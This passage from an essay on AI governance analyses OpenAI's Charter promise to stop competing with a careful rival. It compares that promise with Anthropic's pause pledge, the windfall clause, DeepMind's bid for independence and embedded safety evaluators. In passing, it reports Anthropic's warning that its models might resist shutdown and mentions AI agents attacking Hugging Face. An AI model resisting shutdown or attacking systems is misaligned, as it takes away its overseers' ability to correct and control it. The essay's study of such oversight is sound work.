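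As the Charter words it, the example condition is probably not met. This is less certain than it looks from the last three rows, because all these forecasts are older than GPT-6 Astra, and the Institute has said that recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

Clark and Metaculus's forecasters were also estimating the chance that anyone would succeed, while the clause concerns a particular project. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that someone builds AGI within two years, and three labs are equally close. If their chances are independent, each lab has only about a 26 percent chance, and the overall chance would have to reach 87.5 percent for each to have even odds. If their methods are so alike that all three succeed or fail together, each has a 60 percent chance. Real labs are probably closer to this case, since they copy each other's advances,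 so the condition is easier to meet than it would be if their chances were independent.

### Who is ahead of OpenAI

The research group Epoch AI found that the lead in AI capability changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and that the median leader kept it for about seven weeks. At that rate, it would change hands about 15 times during the two years in the Charter's example. In the invented case of Lab B, it would have changed hands five or six times between January and October, before the two labs signed a deal. The rankings in the 2026 essay could also quickly go out of date, and OpenAI launched a new flagship in September.

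A lab can be ahead of OpenAI today without being likely to finish first. Suppose OpenAI and two rivals each have a 55 percent chance of building AGI within two years, spread evenly over that time and independent of one another. The chance that one of the two rivals finishes first is about 61 percent, but each rival's own chance is only about 30 percent. OpenAI could therefore expect a rival to finish first without knowing which one to help.

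This gives OpenAI an excuse that is hard to refute. Whenever a rival takes the lead, OpenAI can say it expects to regain it within a couple of months, which would often be reasonable given Epoch's figures. Even an executive who meant to keep the promise might never decide that the time had come.

Public rankings are also a poor guide to how close a lab is to AGI because they mostly cover released models. Each lab knows what it has in development but can only guess about the others. A lab that pauses for safety, as OpenAI did in September 2026, will tend to fall in the rankings while less careful rivals rise. If OpenAI relied on rankings alone, its own caution could put a lab it ought not to help in the lead.

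### Whether Anthropic would qualify

Anthropic has the best claim to be the careful rival the Charter describes. Its founders left OpenAI promising to put safety first. Anthropic later said it had trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in early 2022 but held it back to do safety research.

In February 2026 Anthropic also turned down a Pentagon contract over the phrase "all lawful use". It feared that existing law left loopholes for mass surveillance, and that AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The Decoder's *The Pentagon-OpenAI-Anthropic fallout comes down to three words* reports that President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Giving up government business over a principle is better evidence of a company's values than a mission statement is.

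The case against Anthropic can start from its own October 2026 filing for a stock market listing. Nearly a third of the 335-page filing dealt with risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Anthropic warned that its models might resist being shut down, and that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate them and build safeguards. The second warning is almost exactly what OpenAI feared when it wrote the clause. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to "fund a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that safety might not keep up.

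These admissions are weak evidence on either side, because companies have to warn investors about serious risks whether or not they care about safety. Anthropic also described its approach to risk as different from "that of a typical company", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, but it was selling shares at the time.

Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI by some point in 2029. If OpenAI withdrew to give Anthropic more time for safety work, Anthropic could use the time that way, but it would be under pressure not to, because it would still have to pay for the chips in those deals and would now have public shareholders expecting a return on them.

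OpenAI could also object that Anthropic's values differ from its own. In March 2026, Altman defended OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon in a Q&A on X. According to Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026), he thinks an elected government should prevail over private companies and said he was terrified of a world in which AI companies "act like they have more power than the government". Anthropic seems to think it has a duty to resist the government when the two conflict.

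OpenAI and Anthropic are closer on what AI should be allowed to do than their dispute suggests, and they disagree mainly about who should have the final say. OpenAI published its own bans on domestic mass surveillance, autonomous weapons and automated high-risk decisions, though The Decoder found the wording loose. Altman also called the government's treatment of Anthropic "an extremely scary precedent".

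The Charter does not settle this disagreement, because both companies could cite its promise to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". Altman could say that a private company overruling an elected government concentrates power, and Amodei could say the same of a government that watches its own citizens. OpenAI's board could in good faith give the dispute as a reason to refuse Anthropic, or it could treat the dispute as a disagreement about contract terms and help anyway.

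### What OpenAI did on hearing of Anthropic's chatbot

In 2022, OpenAI had to decide how to react to news of a careful rival's progress, although no lab was near AGI. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026), which Daily Sabah also carried, describes the episode, citing four people familiar with the matter. OpenAI officials had considered releasing a chat assistant alongside GPT-4 in March 2023. In mid-November 2022, Altman heard rumors that Anthropic was working on a chatbot and told staff to release one quickly. One of the four people recalled that the deadline was suddenly two weeks away. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, about four months before the date it had considered.

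The Charter did not forbid releasing ChatGPT, because OpenAI had promised to stop competing only late in the race. The release probably did little direct harm, since Altman described ChatGPT as a research preview of existing technology. The story also relies on unnamed sources, and both companies declined to comment on the rivalry between their chief executives.

If this account is accurate, Anthropic's caution gained no time for anyone. Anthropic had held Claude back for months, but OpenAI merely suspected that a release was coming and released its own chatbot first, taking the market. Other laboratories could reasonably have concluded that holding back can lose them the market and that rivals will not do the same. A believable promise to stop competing would have to overcome that lesson.

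OpenAI still reacts to Anthropic in this way. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in 2026, OpenAI took over the contract within hours. On 1 June, Anthropic announced that it had filed confidentially for a stock market listing, and OpenAI announced its own filing a week later. Reuters reports that Altman had clashed with his finance chief, Sarah Friar, over whether OpenAI could be ready in time, though Altman told CNBC that he did not want to rush.

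Anthropic reacts to OpenAI as well. Around late 2024, Amodei moved researchers onto reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, after seeing OpenAI's early success with them. These episodes concern products and contracts, so they are only indirect evidence of what either company would do if the other came within two years of AGI. But the same people would be deciding whether to stop competing and assist, after years of choosing to compete.

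### What OpenAI has said since the Charter

OpenAI reaffirmed both promises in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023, a month after Microsoft's third investment. It described the clause as a promise about "assisting other organizations to advance safety instead of racing with them". This wording was gentler, omitting the words "stop competing" and any requirement that the other organization be ahead. OpenAI did not mention that Microsoft could block a merger.

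The essay also contains OpenAI's clearest explanation of how the profit cap was supposed to reduce risk. OpenAI wrote that it had capped returns so that it would not be "incentivized to attempt to capture value without bound" and risk releasing something catastrophically dangerous. The nonprofit could cancel what the company owed its shareholders if safety required it. In 2019 OpenAI had mainly presented the cap as a way to raise money and share the benefits. By 2023 it was saying the cap would also make the company more careful, but investors' claims of up to $275 billion made that less likely.

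In 2023 OpenAI added that coordination among developers "to slow down at critical junctures" would probably be important, and that the most advanced developers might at some point agree to limit how fast the computing power behind new models grew. A company can support a joint slowdown more easily than the clause, because everyone slows at once and nobody has to concede. A joint slowdown also did better in Gan's model, where the chance of catastrophe fell much further when all three labs slowed than when one did. The drawback is that OpenAI cannot carry out a joint slowdown without its rivals, whereas it could stop competing by itself.

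Meanwhile, OpenAI's nonprofit was rewriting its mission in its annual tax filings. In *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, Willison (2026) compared the filings for 2016 to 2024 and noted that the tax authorities can use the mission wording to judge whether a charity is keeping to its purpose.

| Filing for | What changed |
|---|---|
| 2016 | OpenAI wants to "help the world build safe AI technology" and to share its plans openly |
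| 2018 | It drops the passage about openness and building AI as part of a larger community |
| 2020 | "Humanity as a whole" becomes "humanity" |
| 2021 | The mission becomes to build general-purpose AI, and OpenAI will "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" itself |
| 2022 | It adds that the AI should "safely" benefit humanity |
| 2024 | One sentence remains, to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity" |

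The last change, which removed every mention of safety, got most of the attention. Alnoor Ebrahim, the scholar who noticed it and wrote The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission*, thinks it will now be harder to hold the boards accountable for safety. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, quotes OpenAI's explanation that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal". Her article overstates the change a little by saying that "safely" appeared in every earlier filing. In the filings she reproduces, the word appears only for 2022 and 2023, although the earlier ones mention "safe" AI. Those filings also show five changes rather than six.

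The change in the 2021 filing matters more for the clause. The filings for 2021 to 2023 described OpenAI's mission as building AGI, a mission that would fail if another lab built it. The 2024 filing described the mission as ensuring that AGI benefits everyone, in nearly the words of the Charter's mission sentence, and OpenAI could achieve that even if another lab built AGI. So the shortened mission fits the clause better than the one it replaced, even though it doesn't mention safety. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes Brockman making the same point: "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it".

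Altman's *Our principles*, from 26 April 2026, sets out five principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. Most of it concerns giving many people access to AI. The passage closest to the clause is under resilience, where Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to make sure they have solved serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work".

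Altman's statement goes further than the clause in some ways. OpenAI would hold back because a problem remained unsolved, regardless of who was in the lead, and it could work with a rival whose values it did not share. But Altman wrote only that he expected such periods. He did not say who would decide when one had begun or how long OpenAI would wait for others to join, whereas the Charter contains a commitment and an example of when it would apply. A joint pause also faces the antitrust dispute over the September 2026 calls to slow down, which Stan describes.

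Altman has a serious reason to prefer the newer approach. He opened *Our principles* by warning that a few companies might come to control superintelligence, and promised to resist this. On his blog earlier that month, he compared AGI to a "ring of power" and wrote that the answer was "for no one to have the ring", according to Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*. Under the clause, OpenAI would do the reverse by giving its people and computers to whichever careful lab was about to build AGI. Joining forces with the leader makes things worse if AI is dangerous mainly because a few might control it, but if the main danger is that a hurried developer might lose control of it, one careful leader with no close rival is safer than several hurried ones.

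The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* points out that Altman's alternative to concentrated power is broad access to AI, not a market of many competing providers. OpenAI could supply that access while remaining one of the few companies in control. This weakens his case against the clause, since he seems willing to accept a few powerful developers as long as OpenAI is one of them.

By 30 November 2026 OpenAI was defending competition directly, writing in *People must remain in control of the future* that commercially, "competition drives progress", gives people choice and helps to prevent a concentration of power. OpenAI now proposes to handle the danger of a late-stage race with shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, which could allow it to stay in the race.

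### Whether the clause still stands

Several articles treated the omission from *Our principles* as a deletion. One of them, *OpenAI Rewrites Its Founding Principles for the First Time in Eight Years*, reported that the promise "has been removed entirely from the 2026 version". Desmarais described *Our principles* as an update and wrote that OpenAI "will no longer step aside". She may turn out to be right about what OpenAI will do, but the Charter and *Our principles* are separate pages, and Altman did not edit the Charter when he published *Our principles*.

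OpenAI still had both sentences of the clause on its Charter page on 24 June 2026, two months after *Our principles* appeared, with no notice that anything had replaced them. Removing the page would be awkward because the company agreed with California's attorney general in October 2025 to publish the Charter.

OpenAI does not appear to have said which document governs. It introduces the Charter as "the principles we use to execute on OpenAI's mission", and Altman introduces his list as "the principles that guide our work". *Our principles* does not mention the Charter.

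The Charter has the better formal claim because it is a statement by the whole organization and the California agreement refers to it by name. *Our principles* carries Altman's name alone, and TechRadar's *We will learn quickly and course correct* compares it to a personal mission statement. But employees deciding what to do next week will probably give more attention to the chief executive's latest list than to an eight-year-old page, especially when the list explains the spending on chips and data centers that occupies most of them.

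Altman promised in *Our principles* to be transparent "about when, how, and why our operating principles change". Under that pledge, OpenAI owes the public an explanation if it no longer considers itself bound by the clause. If it does still consider itself bound, it could say so in a sentence, as Not For Private Gain has asked it to. Saying nothing has advantages, since confirming the clause might worry investors before a listing and abandoning it might bring questions from the attorneys general.

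In October 2026 Altman told Vanity Fair that OpenAI would put its mission before its share price, and that if the price dropped, "then it falls" (Dina, 2026, *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second*). OpenAI would need that attitude to keep the clause. But it had no public shareholders when he said this, and he has no equity in the company. A collapse in the price would cost him some money through his stakes in OpenAI's suppliers, but it would cost far more to the employees and investors whose support he would need.

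## Other promises to hold back or share gains

OpenAI's trouble keeping its promises may have been specific to the company, or it may come with any promise of this kind. Four other cases help to tell which. They are a proposal for giving away extreme profits, DeepMind's attempt to gain independence from Google, and two cases involving Anthropic. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, so it has already had to tell investors how much it will do unilaterally.

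### The windfall clause

*The Windfall Clause* (2019), a paper by Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors, proposes that AI companies commit in advance to donate a significant part of any extremely large profits. It defines these as profits a company could earn only through a breakthrough that transforms the economy. The money would be used to benefit humanity broadly, and particularly to reduce any harm from the technology that earned it.

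The share a company gives away would rise in brackets, as with an income tax. For example, a company might promise nothing on annual profits below 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent of the part between 0.1 and 1 percent, 20 percent of the part between 1 and 10 percent, and half of anything higher. World output is about $120 trillion, so these brackets would start at $120 billion, $1.2 trillion and $12 trillion. A company that earned $2 trillion in a year would owe 1 percent of $1.08 trillion plus 20 percent of $800 billion, or about $171 billion.

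| Annual profit | Amount owed | Share of profit |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $0 | 0% |
| $500 billion | $3.8 billion | 0.8% |
| $2 trillion | $171 billion | 8.5% |
| $15 trillion | $3.7 trillion | 24% |

OpenAI promised far more with its profit caps. If it paid out $500 billion a year for ten years, it would owe $38 billion in total under these brackets. Under the 2023 caps, the nonprofit would have received about $4.7 trillion, provided the caps had not risen in the meantime. But a smaller obligation is easier to accept. A company that sees a 1 percent chance of earning $2 trillion a year would expect to give away about $1.7 billion a year, and its investors would keep more than 90 percent of the profit if it came.

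The clause also has a plausible legal basis. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, lets corporations donate to charity, and its courts seldom second-guess directors who make a reasonable business decision. Directors could defend signing early, while the expected cost is low and the company gains goodwill. Making the promise binding is harder, because courts often won't enforce a bare promise of a gift. The company would need to sign a contract with someone who gave something in return and would be willing to sue, such as a foundation set up to receive the money. OpenAI's Charter promised help to an unnamed rival and had no such contract partner.

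No leading developer appears to have signed a windfall clause. The closest equivalent may be Anthropic's recent contribution of 5 percent in stock to a public benefit fund. Amodei cites it as a costly choice, according to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* by Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi. If that means 5 percent of the company, and Anthropic is worth $2 trillion, as some expected before its listing, the gift is worth $100 billion. Under the brackets above, a company would have to earn about $1.6 trillion in a single year to owe that much. Anthropic has also already handed over the stock, so it cannot back out when the profits arrive.

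A windfall clause would probably do little to slow a race. In the two-laboratory example, where each lab loses 20 if there is a disaster, taking 8.5 percent of the winner's prize lowers corner-cutting only from 0.40 to 0.39. If the money went to the losing lab, corner-cutting would fall to 0.33, which is why Tan recommends the clause as a way to share the prize between competitors. But the donations are meant for everyone, so the losing lab would benefit only to the extent that it valued seeing the money well spent.

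### DeepMind's attempt to leave Google's control

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014. DeepMind's founders obtained a promise of an ethics board as part of the sale, then spent years seeking a separate legal structure inside Google. Parmy Olson reported in The Wall Street Journal in May 2021 that they had considered a legal structure used by nonprofits, because they thought no single company should control the powerful AI they hoped to build.

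Hassabis told his staff in April 2021 that the talks were over, according to Olson. Google would keep control, and a board made up mostly of its own senior executives would review the ethics of DeepMind's work. In April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain.

DeepMind's founders wanted the power to refuse their owner, Google, which they would have needed in order to keep any later promise to hold back. They were not asking Google to slow down or give away profits, so their case is only loosely comparable to OpenAI's. They had little to bargain with because they had already sold the company and depended on Google's money. In 2019 alone, Google's parent company wrote off about £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it.

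Unlike DeepMind, OpenAI set up its nonprofit's control before it took Microsoft's money. Its directors therefore had the legal power to dismiss Altman, whereas DeepMind's founders never had comparable power over Google. But OpenAI's directors did not have the staff or computers they needed to make his dismissal last.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if its models outran its ability to keep them safe. It dropped this promise in February 2026, in version 3.0 of the policy. According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, Anthropic replaced it with "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", goals that it publishes and grades itself against.

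Anthropic's pledge had a better trigger than OpenAI's clause because Anthropic needed to know only about its own models and safeguards, whereas OpenAI would have to estimate how close a rival was to AGI and judge the rival's values. But Anthropic itself decided whether its safeguards were good enough, and it could rewrite the policy if the answer was inconvenient.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explained the change to Time. He said that promising to stop alone no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and that the world would be no safer if one company paused while the others kept going.

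Whether Kaplan is right depends on what the other labs would do. Tan's model, in which a rival deploys an equally dangerous system anyway, supports him. Gan's model does not, because the other labs also slow down somewhat, which makes a catastrophe less likely. Kaplan could answer that Gan treats all labs as equally careful, while a pause by Anthropic would leave the race to less careful ones. That argument is the saviour premium again, and any lab that believes it is more careful than its rivals can use it as a reason not to stop.

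Money is the other possible reason. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion when it made the pledge and $380 billion when it dropped it, so a pause would have cost it much more by 2026. Tech Trenches, a critic of the company, does not claim that the higher valuation caused the change, and the timing alone is not enough to establish that.

Soon after dropping the pledge, Anthropic kept its Mythos model from general release between February and June 2026. Amodei later wrote that this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Anthropic thus showed restraint without a promise, but rivals could not have known beforehand that it would, and a commitment slows a race by letting rivals plan on that restraint.

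### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's share prospectus, which became public on 26 October 2026, describes what the company will do alone. Mowshowitz concludes from a close reading that Anthropic will let in outside evaluators whatever its rivals do, but considers the rest of a slowdown useless unless the whole industry takes part. He also finds that the core of its business plan is "closing the loop", or having AI build better AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this.

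Anthropic had nevertheless begun a small slowdown of its own. According to Tech Trenches, it disclosed in its prospectus that it had recently delayed training a new base model "for more than a month" to protect the model from theft. It listed such measures as a risk to investors because they "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". The disclosure is good evidence that the delay was real, since a false statement in a prospectus can bring legal penalties.

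Outsiders have little power to make Anthropic do more. Its seven founders jointly control a single share that always carries 50.1 percent of the vote on ordinary matters, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body overseen by experts in AI safety and public policy, can elect a majority of the board. But Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if employees holding a special class of shares side with them.

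This arrangement protects the founders from shareholders who might object to a costly pause, but also from anyone who might want a pause the founders don't want. OpenAI's Foundation has a stronger formal position because it alone appoints the company's directors, though most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board.

### What Amodei and Altman promised in September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing the rate at which AI companies improve their models. He argued that AI had begun to speed up the development of better AI, and that the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July would have been far more dangerous if they had been more capable. He wanted enough time to make each model safe and let outsiders confirm it, but did not propose halting training.

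Amodei's plan had three steps, and Anthropic committed itself to the first, which was to give outside evaluators continuing access to its systems, much like an employee's, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The second step was for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, which would need government support. The third was an agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone could verify one.

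Altman replied the same day. "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," he wrote, and he promised that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators "with employee-like access", according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026). He asked for nothing in exchange, but he did not commit OpenAI to any particular slowdown.

Both companies had therefore agreed to monitoring, but neither had promised to slow down alone. This makes sense if rivals would overtake a company that slowed. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". But it also means the companies could put off slowing down, the more demanding part of the plan, indefinitely while they wait for others to act.

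It has mostly been waiting since. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump rejected a slowdown and China called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) had already warned in June that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause. Within a week of the exchange, the companies were defendants in *Buist v. Anthropic*.

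Altman also told Fortune that OpenAI no longer planned to list its shares that year, because it would be an "ill-advised moment to go public". The delay was less of a sacrifice than it sounded, because OpenAI had already indicated that it would probably not be ready until the following year, as Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* points out. Anthropic went ahead with its own listing on 19 November.

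### How much the evaluators can see

Anthropic moved first, and by 15 October it had given six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, office space, company hardware and roughly the access its own risk assessment teams have. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks and incidents, but it can demand narrow redactions, and METR may say publicly that it disagrees with them. Anthropic gives its other evaluators less, and SecureBio, which reviews the company's work on biological and chemical weapons risks, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

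Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that before Anthropic agreed to these terms, both it and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, for fear of leaking trade secrets.

METR published its first findings from inside Anthropic on 5 November. It estimated that performance on well-defined tasks was improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that about 80 percent of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI. Anthropic let METR publish these findings even though they strengthen the case for restraining companies like Anthropic. But according to Tech Trenches, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders still have to take much of the analysis on trust.

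OpenAI offered less than Altman had promised. On 16 November, its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR and three research companies, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. OpenAI said they would get some of the resources its own researchers use, such as source code, training data and unfinished models, "based on what each evaluation needs", as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

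The outside assessments of OpenAI have considerable limits. Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months, but OpenAI can withhold information to protect security or trade secrets and will choose which employees Apollo may interview, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Transluce can use only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI approves in advance. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's work would be narrower than the assessment METR had proposed in October. Mother Jones is not a neutral judge, since its publisher is suing OpenAI, but these terms come from the companies' own announcements.

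Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but concludes that the program does not meet Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI presented the program as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that Trump and six technology companies signed in late September, and did not mention Altman's 12 September pledge. OpenAI may be retreating from that pledge by keeping a weaker one that it made later. The program may also be a first stage, as OpenAI's title suggests.

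Mowshowitz is less severe about Anthropic, but in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* he judges that the commitment has not "entirely survived contact with reality" at either company. He attributes this to the secrets that even a well-meaning company has to protect, which make full access expensive and annoying.

### Waiting alone and waiting together

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had unilaterally delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. He wrote that the delay was not a response to any incident and called it "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage.

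His description is fair by one measure. Epoch found that the median leader keeps its lead for about seven weeks, so a six-week delay could use up nearly all of that time. But Anthropic delayed one training run and kept releasing products, including two new models ten days before its listing. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or can tell when the work that justifies the delay is finished.

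Anthropic has also agreed, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research into making future models more capable. Safety research is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to impose a similar wait of 60 to 90 days on every frontier laboratory. The difference roughly indicates how much Anthropic values reciprocity, since it would accept a wait four to six times as long if its rivals had to wait too.

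Anthropic's proposals to Congress have not always been so strict. In October, Politico reported that the company had been promoting a draft bill that would let a judge halt a model only if it posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The bill would also have overridden some state rules, whereas Amodei now wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states may exceed.

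Amodei's November essay contains something like the 2023 pledge. He believes it is possible to build AI safely, but says that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Like the earlier pledge, this makes no exception for a race in which competitors are ahead. But it is much weaker, because it depends entirely on what Anthropic's leaders believe, and Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how they would discover that they were wrong.

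OpenAI published a comparable statement the same day, saying it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it and asking every frontier lab to make the same commitment. Like Amodei, OpenAI gave no numerical threshold for stopping and did not say who would enforce one.

The AI Futures Project thinks these measures fall far short. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would probably require an international agreement, because it would take many years of slower development, longer than America's lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to buy time and show China that the United States was serious. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

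### The five cases compared

| Case | What was promised | Trigger | Who could enforce it | Did rivals have to reciprocate? | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's clause and profit caps | To stop competing with a careful rival and help it; to give profits above the caps to the nonprofit | A rival close to AGI; investors reaching their caps | The nonprofit's board and, in part, the attorneys general | No | Clause still published but never used; caps removed in October 2025 |
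| Windfall clause | To donate a rising share of extreme profits | Profits above a set share of world output | Whoever signed the contract with the company | No | No leading developer appears to have signed |
| DeepMind's independence | Nothing binding; the founders sought a separate legal structure | None | Google, as owner | No | Google ended the talks in 2021 |
| Anthropic's pause pledge | To pause if safeguards fell behind its models | Anthropic's own finding that they had | Anthropic | No | Dropped in February 2026 |
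| September 2026 pacing commitments | To admit evaluators; to slow down together | None for evaluators; an agreement or law for slowing down | Evaluators can object publicly, but cannot compel | Not for evaluators; yes for a general slowdown | Evaluators admitted with less access than promised; no general slowdown |

OpenAI's caps and Anthropic's pledge, the two promises that companies abandoned, each bound one company but not its rivals. Both promises became much more expensive to keep as the companies grew, and both companies blamed competition for the change. In each case, the people who wanted the promise gone were well placed to change it.

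The promises that survive have required less of those who made them. OpenAI has never had to act on its clause. A company that admits evaluators gives up some secrecy and staff time, but it need not delay a model. Evaluators also got access almost at once, before either company had grown enough to have a reason to refuse, and METR can complain publicly if a company cuts back its access.

OpenAI's profit caps were contractual and Anthropic's pledge was only a company policy, but both companies dropped their promises. Because the caps were contractual, OpenAI had to give its nonprofit about a quarter of the company in exchange for removing them, and it needed two attorneys general not to object. Anthropic removed its pledge by publishing a new version of the policy, without owing anyone compensation.

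Reciprocity is harder to judge, because no promise in the table that depended on rivals has yet taken effect. It ought to help promises hold, since competition was the stated reason for dropping both promises, and Anthropic says it would accept a longer wait if everyone had to.

Five cases are too few to distinguish between these explanations, especially since two of the five never became binding promises and the evaluators have been at work for only a few months. The cases are also not independent, because Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI and knew what had happened to the clause, and the companies have been reacting to each other ever since. Companies may also have kept smaller promises that attracted no attention, in which case promises of this kind are less fragile than they appear here.
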